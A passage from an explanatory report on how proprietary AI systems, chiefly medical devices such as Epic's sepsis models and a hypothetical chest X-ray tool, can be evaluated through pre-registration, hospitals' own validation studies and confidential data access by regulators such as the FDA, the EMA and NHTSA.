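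Legal duties seem to help even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that sponsors had posted summary results for 46% of 1,091 trials, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials under US mandates. Part of that gap may reflect who runs the trials. Industry paid for about two thirds of the covered trials in the 2008–2012 study. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, notes that large companies generally report better than academic centres and credits the companies' dedicated compliance departments.

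It is harder to show that registration made the published literature more honest. Kien and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no evidence that registration, or any other remedy then in use, had solved the problem. Fagan cites a 2022 review that drew on a comparison of older and newer antidepressant trials. It found that reporting had increased after the 2007 law but that a strong bias towards publishing positive results remained. Registration has been better at exposing selective reporting than at preventing it. Researchers could count the switched outcomes and name Bruckner's 98 missing trials only because they had an earlier record to compare against.

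### How little of this has reached AI

Most AI evaluations fall outside these laws. The American registration requirement applies to interventional trials, in which researchers assign people to a treatment or procedure, but not to observational studies, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. Running the X-ray system on stored images changes nobody's care, so an evaluator does not have to register it. The European rules described above concern medicines, and none of these laws covers a credit score or a driving system.

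The best available count for medical AI is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which covers devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It reports 34 devices with registered trials, 12 with results on the register, 12 with a peer-reviewed publication and three with a trial of patient outcomes. Radiology had the largest gap, with registered trials for three of its 1,059 devices.

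The figure of three depends on a strict definition, which counted a trial only if its primary endpoint was something like death, serious illness, readmission to hospital, quality of life or the ability to carry out daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another indirect measure as their primary endpoint, and another three measured processes such as workflow. An accuracy trial is the right test of a claim that a system catches 90% of nodules, but it can't show that catching them helps patients live longer.

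The figure of 34 is probably too low, though a full count is unlikely to close the gap with 1,357. The researchers found registrations through links on the FDA's public summary pages, some of which they could not read in full, so they would have missed trials that hospitals registered independently after a device went on sale. They also describe all 34 trials as prospective, meaning planned before the data were collected, but their own table classes four as retrospective. Without a comparison group of ordinary devices, the study can't show that AI is worse than the rest of the industry.

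The paper recommends that anyone evaluating a patient-facing AI system register the study beforehand, with a public protocol and analysis plan. It also recommends that the FDA require this before clearing medium- and high-risk devices. Until a regulator does so, buyers such as hospital groups could follow the journals' example and accept only registered evaluations as evidence in tenders. This would give developers a commercial reason to register without requiring a new law.

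### What the registration should contain

The fields below are a proposal, not an existing standard. They combine information that trial registers collect with details that matter only for software. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file and used to check later whether the file has changed. The last column shows which entries the register could temporarily keep sealed.

| Field | Example for the X-ray system | What it guards against | Can publication wait? |
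|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Version 3.2, with its build number | Testing one version and advertising another | Until the version goes on sale |
| Fingerprint of the test set | One code covering 700 X-rays and their correct diagnoses | Dropping hard cases or revising diagnoses afterwards | No |
| Population | Every adult with a chest X-ray at one named hospital from March to June | Choosing an easier group of patients | The hospital's name can, until results appear |
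| Metric | Sensitivity per patient, plus false alarms per 100 patients | Switching to a more flattering measure | No |
| Alarm threshold | Any score of 0.42 or above | Moving the threshold once the scores are known | Until results appear |
| Analysis plan | Unreadable images count as misses; men and women reported separately | Settling awkward cases in the system's favour | Until results appear |
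| Results date | 31 December, whatever the results show | Silence after a bad result | No |

Choices in the analysis plan can affect the result more than people expect. Suppose the system rejects 10 of the 140 X-rays with nodules as unreadable and finds 120 of the other 130. If the evaluator leaves out the rejected images, sensitivity is 92%. If the evaluator counts them as misses, it is 86%. Either choice can be defended, so the evaluator has to make it before knowing which gives the better score.

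If the test set does not exist yet on the day of registration, the evaluator registers the rule for selecting patients, collects the X-rays and diagnoses, and adds the fingerprint before running the system on any of them. The fingerprint should cover the diagnoses as well as the images, because a radiologist who has seen the system's answers may be tempted to decide that a nodule it missed was not a nodule.

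Bruckner's team found 47 incomplete documents, so the last field should contain more than a promise to publish "results" by a certain date. The registration should include the blank table that the evaluator will fill in, with space for the numbers of patients tested, nodules present, nodules found and false alarms. Whoever runs the register can then quickly see whether the report is complete.

Evaluators of medical systems can already use ClinicalTrials.gov, which accepts studies that the law does not require to be registered. Such studies make up most of its more than 500,000 entries. In other sectors, a regulator or an industry body could run a registry, provided that it dates each entry and keeps earlier versions visible. The developer should not be able to edit the record.

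Reporting the results also costs money. Fagan's 40 hours apply to a clinical trial. A simple accuracy test should take less time, but a small academic group can still run out of money before writing up. The evaluator can budget for this work. A funder can also hold back part of its payment until the results are on the register, an idea that Kien and colleagues found among proposals for medical research.

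### What competitors can learn from it

Drug companies have long objected that registering a trial reveals to rivals what they are working on. Kien and colleagues found this concern in several of the articles they reviewed, along with academics' worry about losing exclusive use of their ideas. AI developers could raise the same objection. If the X-ray company registers a test of version 4 on children, competitors learn that the company plans to enter that market and roughly when. The name of the hospital may also reveal a prospective customer.

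A registration reveals much less about how the product works. It contains no weights, training images or labelling instructions, and a competitor cannot reconstruct the test set from a properly made fingerprint. The threshold is more sensitive in some sectors. A rival could do little with the X-ray system's threshold, but the threshold of a bank's fraud detector would help fraudsters. The bank's evaluator could keep that number sealed even after publishing the results, and have the regulator confirm that it did not change.

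Medicine has precedents for this sort of delay. In Europe, sponsors generally submit results within a year, but for one category of adult-only trials, the EMA register does not publish the results until 30 months after the trial ends. In the United States, sponsors can apply for a certificate that postpones reporting for certain trials, according to the FDAAA Compliance Tracker, a website that monitors compliance with the 2007 law. The European arrangement is the better model for AI because the register receives the information on time and only the public waits.

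An evaluator could do the same by depositing the complete registration on the first day and publishing only part of it. The public entry would show that an evaluation exists, who is conducting it, which metric it uses and when the results are due. The register would publish the sealed fields on a fixed date or when the product goes on sale, whichever comes first. The developer must not be able to extend that date, and should not be able to seal the existence of the evaluation, since it could then hide an unfavourable one.

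Thirty months would be far too long for most AI products, which may have gone through several versions by then. A system already in use has little left to protect, because competitors can see that it exists and what it is for. Meanwhile, patients are exposed to whatever faults the evaluation finds.

### When the developer updates the model midway

A developer may release a new version of its software while the evaluator is still collecting cases, so the version tested may be obsolete by the end of the trial. The study of 1,357 devices lists this among the reasons companies hesitate to run trials.

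The simplest solution is to freeze the version. The hospital keeps a copy of version 3.2 and uses it until the evaluation ends, even if its radiologists have moved on to 3.3 for daily work. This is practical when the software runs on the hospital's own computers. It is harder when the software runs on the developer's servers, because the developer has to agree to keep the old version available.

If freezing is impossible, the evaluator should report each version separately. Suppose version 3.2 finds 60 of the first 70 nodules (86%) and version 3.3 finds 66 of the next 70 (94%). Pooling the results gives a sensitivity of exactly 90%, but neither version achieved that figure. With only 70 nodules each, both separate estimates are also rough. If the evaluator has kept the images, running version 3.3 on the first 70 nodules as well gives a fairer comparison, as long as the developer has not seen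 those images.

The evaluator must publish the results even if the developer updates the system during the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer who hears that version 3.2 is doing badly could release 3.3 and declare the evaluation out of date. The evaluator can make this less likely by withholding interim scores from the developer. If a fault might be harming patients, however, the evaluator should tell the developer at once, and the developer should fix it. The evaluator still publishes the results for 3.2 on the registered date, and adds a dated amendment for 3.3 that leaves the original entry visible.

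A developer that has given the FDA a plan for future changes to its device can attach the relevant part to the registration, and the evaluator can state in advance which changes will trigger a new test. Adding a button to the screen might not trigger one, but retraining the model or moving the threshold should, even if the developer considers the change minor.

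## Testing a proprietary system on the evaluator's own data

Once the plan is on a register, the evaluator needs cases with known outcomes. A hospital has many of these, so it can run a developer's software on its own patients' data and compare the results with what happened to the patients. Because this form of external validation requires none of the developer's data, most of the usual reasons for secrecy do not apply.

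Several groups of hospitals have tested the sepsis models of Epic Systems, an American health-records company, in this way. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. Epic's models calculate a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022.

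### Version 1 in outside tests

Epic built version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies covering 11 sites and about 920,000 encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

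*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 University of Michigan hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those alarms were correct. It caught a third of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis in two Houston emergency departments came after the sepsis had begun.

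The Michigan researchers measured the model's accuracy differently from Epic, but did not accuse the company of miscalculating. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after staff had acted. Epic's figure therefore measured how well the model agreed with clinicians who had recognised sepsis, while a hospital buying an early-warning system wants to know whether it will warn clinicians before they recognise sepsis themselves. Epic later said, in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, that the consensus definition it now uses did not exist when it developed the first model.

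Patel and colleagues also compared Epic's figures for its other models with outside results.

| Model | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Deterioration Index | Unplanned intensive care or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned Readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
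| End-of-Life Care Index | Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Patient No-Show | Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Intensive care mortality | Death in hospital | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Emergency admission | Need for a hospital bed | Not given | 0.84 | 1 |

Two of the models did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported. Some of the larger gaps between Epic's figures and the outside results are partly due to which patients were studied. Two of the three outside studies of the End-of-Life Care Index included only people with cancer, whose risks are more alike and so harder to rank. The third followed 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUROC of 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89.

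Most of the pooled studies concerned Epic's first-generation models, as the company told TechTarget, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of the sepsis model in August 2025.

### Setting up a fair test

The safest approach is to run the system silently, so that it calculates scores but nobody treating patients sees them. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, did this with version 2 before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe the process:

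1. The hospitals matched the model's inputs, such as laboratory results and nurses' observations, to the corresponding fields in their own records.
2. They trained the model locally on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023.
3. They stored its scores for five and a half months in 2024, without changing the version or settings, for a population that did not overlap with the training one.
4. They searched the records for sepsis cases, and read 35 patients' files to confirm that the search worked.
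5. They compared the stored scores with the outcomes.

Hiding alerts from staff during the test matters because an alert can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. The usual definition of sepsis counts only patients for whom staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, a patient may count as a sepsis case only because of the alert, which will then look correct. An alert can also lead to early treatment that prevents organ damage, which makes a useful alert look false.

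Even in a silent test, measured performance depends on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 with the consensus definition used to train the model, and 0.94 with a definition based on the rules for hospital quality reporting. All three figures are accurate, but someone selling the model would presumably quote the highest.

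Evaluators also have to decide which scores to count. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could give a high score to a patient a doctor was already treating. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when only scores from before treatment counted. In their own test of version 2, the AUROC did not fall when they left out scores from after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, at least with the consensus definition. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they left out scores from after the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

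A less obvious choice is whether to count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals that ran version 2 silently. To count by patient, they took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if it never did. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of alarms were correct. To count by prediction, they checked the recent scores every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC was then 0.62, and 4% of alarms were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

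The first method is useful for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, while the second better reflects the work of a nurse who has to respond to each alarm. An evaluator can report both, provided they specify in the registration which is the main result.

Many hospitals mute repeat alarms for several hours so that staff receive fewer of them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alarms that would have been correct. A hospital that plans to mute alarms should include the muting rule in its test.

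Other kinds of AI need different measures, and the most common measure may not be the most useful. In radiotherapy, AI systems outline the organs that the radiation should avoid. Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues (2025) compared six commercial products in *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*. They note that most studies measure how much the AI's outline overlaps with an expert's, but that this overlap is only weakly related to how long staff spend correcting the outline. A department that hopes to save time should therefore measure correction time.

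### Version 2 at four health systems

The largest test of version 2 is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covers 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. No patient data left any site. Each team analysed its own records with the same methods, and the researchers pooled only the results. (Shared software can extend this approach to many more hospitals.)

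To make the sites comparable, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
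| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the results are close to the developer's. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86. Michigan's result was just below that range, Oregon's was within it, and Emory's and MetroHealth's were above it. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88, and an outsider without Epic's test reports cannot tell why the two ranges differ.

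A good AUROC still leaves staff with many false alarms. Of 1,000 encounters in Michigan, 41 involve sepsis. With a sensitivity of 60%, the model catches about 25 of them. With a specificity of 83%, it also raises false alarms for 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people, so 25 of its 188 alarms (13%) are correct. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

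Copying another hospital's settings is risky. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, the model would raise fewer false alarms but catch well under 60% of sepsis cases.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless the result of a standard blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a result. These patients made up nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as misses lowers the share the model caught from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is defensible because many of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that a warning would have added little. But a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis patients the system will flag in time needs the lower figure.

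The hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care, so the test was not silent. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have influenced who received cultures and antibiotics, which would have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely.

They also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so comparing version 2 with the pooled figure of 0.65 would overstate the improvement.

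All four sites had tuned version 2 on their own past patients, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning. The three Boston-area hospitals used the untuned version, and their patient-level AUROC of 0.86 is within the same range. This result comes from only one health system, but it is encouraging for small hospitals, which may have too few encounters for tuning. Epic recommends at least 35,000, according to Patel and colleagues.

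A hospital can also use its own records to compare how a system performs for different groups of patients. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from each group's rate of sepsis, but Tuttle and colleagues found a large difference by age. Among patients without sepsis, 32% of those over 69 triggered an alarm, compared with under 1% of those younger than 34. Staff on a ward for older people would therefore see many false alarms.

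### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the X-ray system's sensitivity to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. The margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the expected sensitivity and n is the number of nodules in the test. For p = 0.9 and a margin of 0.03, n is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 385. The earlier example, with a margin of five points, required only about 140, because the number of cases grows with the square of the precision.

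If 2% of X-rays show a nodule, and each of those shows only one, the hospital needs about 19,250 images to find 385 nodules. A clinic that takes 100 chest X-rays each working day would need about nine months to collect that many. At the chest hospital, where 20% of patients have a nodule, 1,925 images would be enough.

A hospital with an archive can move faster by selecting 385 X-rays with nodules and a random sample of similar size without them. This gives good estimates of sensitivity and specificity from fewer than 800 images. The evaluator has to calculate the positive predictive value using the real prevalence of 2%, rather than the sample's rate of about 50%. If the hospital finds the nodules by searching old radiology reports, the test will leave out the faint ones that its radiologists missed.

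Small hospitals struggle to find enough cases for a precise test. Two critical access hospitals (a US category of small, mostly rural hospitals) in Mass General Brigham's group had 11,215 encounters during the study but only 102 sepsis cases. With so few cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

A smaller project can still be worthwhile. If staff reviewed the records of 200 patients who triggered a silent alarm and found that 13% had sepsis, they would know the positive predictive value to within about five percentage points. They could then judge whether the alarms were worth the interruption, though they would not learn how many cases the system missed.

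### Questions the hospital's own data cannot answer

**Why the system fails.** Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth, where the model did best, began in the emergency department, compared with fewer than half at Michigan and Oregon. But Michigan and Oregon also had sicker patients and longer stays, and four sites are too few to separate these explanations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of version 1 at nine hospitals, which found worse performance where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. That study could also offer only a possible reason. To narrow down the cause, an evaluator would want to know which kinds of patients the developer trained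 the model on.

A hospital that tests a model on its own records has to take the developer's word that those records were not in the training data, unless it uses only patients who arrived after training ended. Mass General Brigham could check its test records for overlap with the records it had used for local training because it held both sets. It could not check for overlap with the data from the three outside health systems that Epic used to develop the model.

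Published results may not reflect how the system performs at other hospitals. The studies by Wong, Dutta and Tuttle and their colleagues cover 21 hospitals, while 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025. The hospitals that publish tend to have researchers, data specialists and often a medical school, and they may also be better at installing the software. Patel and colleagues add that studies with poor results may be less likely to be published, in which case even their own modest averages are too high.

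In other sectors, the deployer's own decisions may prevent it from observing some outcomes. A bank can run a vendor's credit score on past applicants, but it knows whether they repaid only if it lent to them. If the bank would have approved some rejected applicants using the new score, its records cannot show whether they would have repaid.

Finally, accuracy alone does not show whether a system helps patients. The Deterioration Index has a pooled AUROC of only 0.79, but Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that mortality fell by 18% when a New Jersey hospital group connected the index's alerts directly to emergency teams. Epic (2021) also publicised an independent study of its sepsis warning system, in which patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes. These results depend on what staff do after an alert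 as well as on the model, so a hospital with fewer nurses might not reproduce them. To measure the benefit, it would have to compare patients treated with and without the alerts, ideally in a randomised trial.

### Why outside results arrive late

The Michigan study of version 1 appeared in June 2021, about three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun developing version 2 in February 2021; if so, the study's publication did not prompt the new model. The first outside study of version 2, which covered a single emergency department, came out in 2025, and the four-system study followed in February 2026.

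Collecting the data took up little of this time. Tuttle and colleagues needed only 11 weeks of patient records, and Dutta and colleagues less than six months. Both studies were published 19 months after the last patient in their data. Before collection could start, a hospital also had to adopt the new version, connect it to its records and usually tune it. The four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues all began collecting data in August 2023 or later.

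Some of the delay is unavoidable, since nobody can test a model on new patients before the model exists, but the rest is easier to shorten. A hospital can start the silent test on the day it installs the software. Unless its contract with the developer restricts publication, it can also post the results on a register as soon as it has them, without waiting for a journal. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to budget for both the first test and continued monitoring. Because each update requires another evaluation, Rusanov and colleagues advise buyers to find out whether they can run an old version alongside a new one or go back to it. A hospital with that option can keep using the tested version until the new one passes the same test.

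## Giving the data to a regulator in confidence

A hospital that tests the X-ray system on its own patients cannot find out whether the developer's test patients were also in the training data, or whether the radiologists who labelled the images missed faint nodules. A regulator can find out from the developer's files, which it can demand and keep confidential. This protects trade secrets better than publication does, and the developer's main burden is the time needed to prepare the files. But the public sees the regulator's conclusion without the evidence behind it, so it has to rely on the regulator having the staff and skill to examine the files.

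### How American and European drug regulators came to see different data

When a company applies to sell a new drug in the United States, the FDA expects the records of individual trial participants as well as the company's report. For studies that began after 17 December 2016, the data must follow standard electronic formats. One format holds the original measurements, and another holds the figures the company derived from them for its analysis. A reviewer can therefore trace a percentage in the report back to individual patients' records, rerun the main analysis and try different assumptions.

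Suppose a company reports that, among patients who completed a trial, 60% improved on its drug and 50% on a placebo. The individual records show that 400 of the 500 patients on the drug completed the trial, as did 480 of the 500 on the placebo, so 240 improved in each group. If the regulator's reviewer counts everyone who dropped out as not improved, the drug's advantage disappears. The reviewer can then check when those patients left and what their last measurements were, to judge which way of counting is fairer. An agency that has only the report must ask the company and rely on its answer.

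The EMA's assessors have long worked mainly from companies' summaries and study reports. *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials* explains that these come in a format that does not allow further analysis. According to an older Pink Sheet article, *Sea change at EMA*, the agency hoped to require patient-level data within a few years and reanalyse them itself, because it had long-standing concerns about the robustness of companies' own analyses. Its current target for routine submission of raw data is 2028, according to the headline of another Pink Sheet article, *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*.

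European law already lets regulators request these data for a particular medicine. But regulators have lacked a routine in which the data arrive with every application and people are ready to analyse them.

### What the European pilot found

In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies could choose to submit patient-level data with an application for a new medicine or a change to an existing one. The EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, which were included by December 2023. Analysts used the data to examine whether the medicines were safe and effective, study how the body handles them, and choose which trial sites inspectors should visit.

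The EMA then surveyed participants. Of those who answered, 83% thought the data added value to the assessment, and 93% thought it added value in choosing inspection sites. These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because the report does not give the number of respondents, all of whom had taken part in a small, voluntary project. The 83% includes anyone who saw value in at least one of five areas, such as better teamwork or fewer questions to the company. The EMA did not assess the same applications without the data, so the survey can't show whether the data changed any decision or made it faster.

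The national regulators' actions are more persuasive evidence than their survey answers. For each application, a lead team writes the main assessment and other countries send comments. Some of these countries also analysed the data and used the results in their comments, even though the lead teams were already analysing it.

Participants also found that the network of European regulators needed more people who could program statistical analyses, more biostatisticians and more specialists in modelling how a dose affects the body. Many assessors knew little about the standard data formats, and different agencies preferred different software. Outside contractors could do some of the work, but they might be less flexible if their contracts fixed the tasks and deadlines in advance, which matters because an assessor who spots something odd in the data usually wants to run an analysis that nobody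 planned.

Later reports add more cases but no comparable results. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) lists ten procedures by June 2025. Eight were applications for new products, including two biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines), and two were changes to existing authorisations. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) counts thirteen procedures by December 2025, all still voluntary, and its foreword calls the pilot successful. That is few for more than three years, given that EMA recommended over 100 medicines for approval in 2024 alone. In 2025 EMA planned a follow-up report for the end of 2026, but it now expects to publish one in the second quarter of 2027.

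The regulators are nonetheless preparing to make submission routine. Under the European Commission's proposal for reforming medicines law, companies would submit these data with each first application. The HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026), a workplan from the EMA and the heads of the national agencies, states that the pilot "will transition to systematic submission" for medicines that the EU authorises centrally. It schedules this for 2026 to 2028 but gives no date from which every application must include the data.

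According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the EU published the final version of the reformed law on 3 December 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028. The workplan is good evidence that European regulators intend to receive patient-level data routinely by then. It is weaker evidence that the law requires companies to provide it, because regulators wrote the plan before the final wording was adopted.

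For many companies the extra work should be modest. All the trial data that companies submitted in the pilot followed standard formats that the FDA uses, so a company that also sells in the United States has already done most of the preparation. Applicants complained mainly about the mechanics of submission, such as unclear technical instructions.

### An equivalent for AI

In AI, a fairly close counterpart to patient-level trial data is a table with one row for each test case. For the X-ray system, each row could give the hospital, scanner, patient's age and sex, correct diagnosis, model's score and software version. The table contains no images or weights, so a competitor could not use it to build the product.

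A regulator with the test data could find weaknesses that don't show in the overall result. Suppose the system found 450 of the 500 nodules in the developer's test set, which matches the 90% in the brochure. When the regulator sorts the rows by scanner, it finds that the system caught 390 of 420 nodules on fixed machines (93%) but only 60 of 80 on portable ones (75%), which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds. The regulator can also move the alarm threshold, or count unreadable images as misses, without asking the developer to recalculate anything.

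The table can't show that the diagnoses are correct or that the developer included every case. To check either, the regulator needs the images, the patient lists or both. The regulator could sensibly require the table from every developer and ask for the underlying files only when something in the table looks wrong or the risk is high.

Drug regulators benefit from industry-wide data formats, but AI developers have no equivalent for test results. If 40 developers send tables with different columns and definitions, the regulator's staff will spend their time cleaning data. Agreeing on the columns would be an easy first step and would reveal no secrets.

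### What the EU AI Act lets authorities demand

Article 74 of the AI Act gives European authorities full access to the data, not just a table. The developer does not always have to hand over copies, because the access can take place remotely, through a software interface with security safeguards. The X-ray developer could keep its million images on its own servers while an authority's analysts search them for patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

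The Act treats source code as a last resort, which suits most claims about sector AI, since checking the six claims examined earlier doesn't require the code.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep the data they receive confidential. They may request only the data they strictly need to assess a system's risk, must protect it against intruders, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They must also respect trade secrets, including source code, except in cases set out in EU trade-secret law, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. A developer that answers a request with incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

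Confidentiality clauses in licences also often allow disclosure that the law compels. An authority that can legally demand the data may therefore be able to inspect images that the 40 hospitals' licences would bar a hired auditor from seeing.

For many products, the first outsider to see the data will be a notified body, usually a private certification company that the developer pays to check the product before it goes on sale. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives these bodies similar access to the data. If a notified body is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

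Because of the 2026 postponement, authorities cannot use most of these powers until December 2027, or until August 2028 for products such as the X-ray system. Until then, nobody can know how often they will ask for training data or how well they will handle a million images.

### What the FDA receives for an AI device and what it publishes

The FDA generally learns less about an AI device than about a new drug. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the agency asks developers to describe where their training and test data came from, which patients the data represent and how experts decided the correct answers. It also asks for performance results, including those for different groups of patients. Under the guidance, a copy of the training images is not a standard part of the application, but the agency can ask for more, including case-by-case results. Without them, its reviewers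 rely on what the developer reports, much as European drug assessors relied on drug companies before the pilot.

Hospitals and researchers see even less. Three studies published in 2025 examined what the FDA's public documents contain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 authorized in 2024. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, by Windecker, Baj and colleagues, covers the most, with 903 devices.

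| Devices | What the public documents gave about patients | What they gave about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 691 cleared from 1995 to July 2023 | Demographic characteristics for 4.5% | Study design for 53.3%, sample size for 46.7% |
| 903 listed by August 2024 | Of the 505 with a reported clinical study, data by sex for 28.7% and by age for 23.2% | A clinical study for 55.9% |
| 168 authorised in 2024 | Sex for 43.5%, race or ethnicity for 15.5% | Sensitivity for 32.1% |

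Of the 691 summaries, 95.5% did not describe the patients' demographics. A hospital with many older patients therefore usually cannot learn from the summaries whether anyone tested the product on older people.

The higher figures for 2024 suggest some improvement, but the studies counted different things. Stating how many women took part in a test is easier than reporting how accurate the system was for women. Among summaries for the 691 devices, the share that reported checking for differences between groups rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% in the newer ones, but the share that reported results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

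The documents for 218 of the 903 devices stated that the developer had done no clinical study, and those for another 180 did not state whether the developer had done one. The lack of studies is partly a result of the substantial-equivalence route, and where the developer did no study, the FDA may have no clinical data to keep confidential.

Windecker and colleagues also looked at 43 devices that developers had recalled, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. Only 30% of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of those still available. These figures don't show that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because two thirds of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with about a quarter of the others, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. One recall in the study of 691 devices, for example, was for short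 battery life.

Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI medical devices like the FDA's, so a researcher there could not easily start such a count.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Regulators can also collect confidential records after a product goes on sale. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems and of cars in which software steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

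Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, they must also send monthly reports of lesser crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three entries as confidential business information:

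- the version of the automated system
- whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions for which the company designed it
- the written account of what happened

NHTSA still receives all three. Outside researchers can count a company's crashes and see where they happened, but without these entries they can't tell whether the software caused a crash or whether an update made the system worse. Some companies withhold more than others. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo generally let NHTSA publish the accounts of Waymo crashes.

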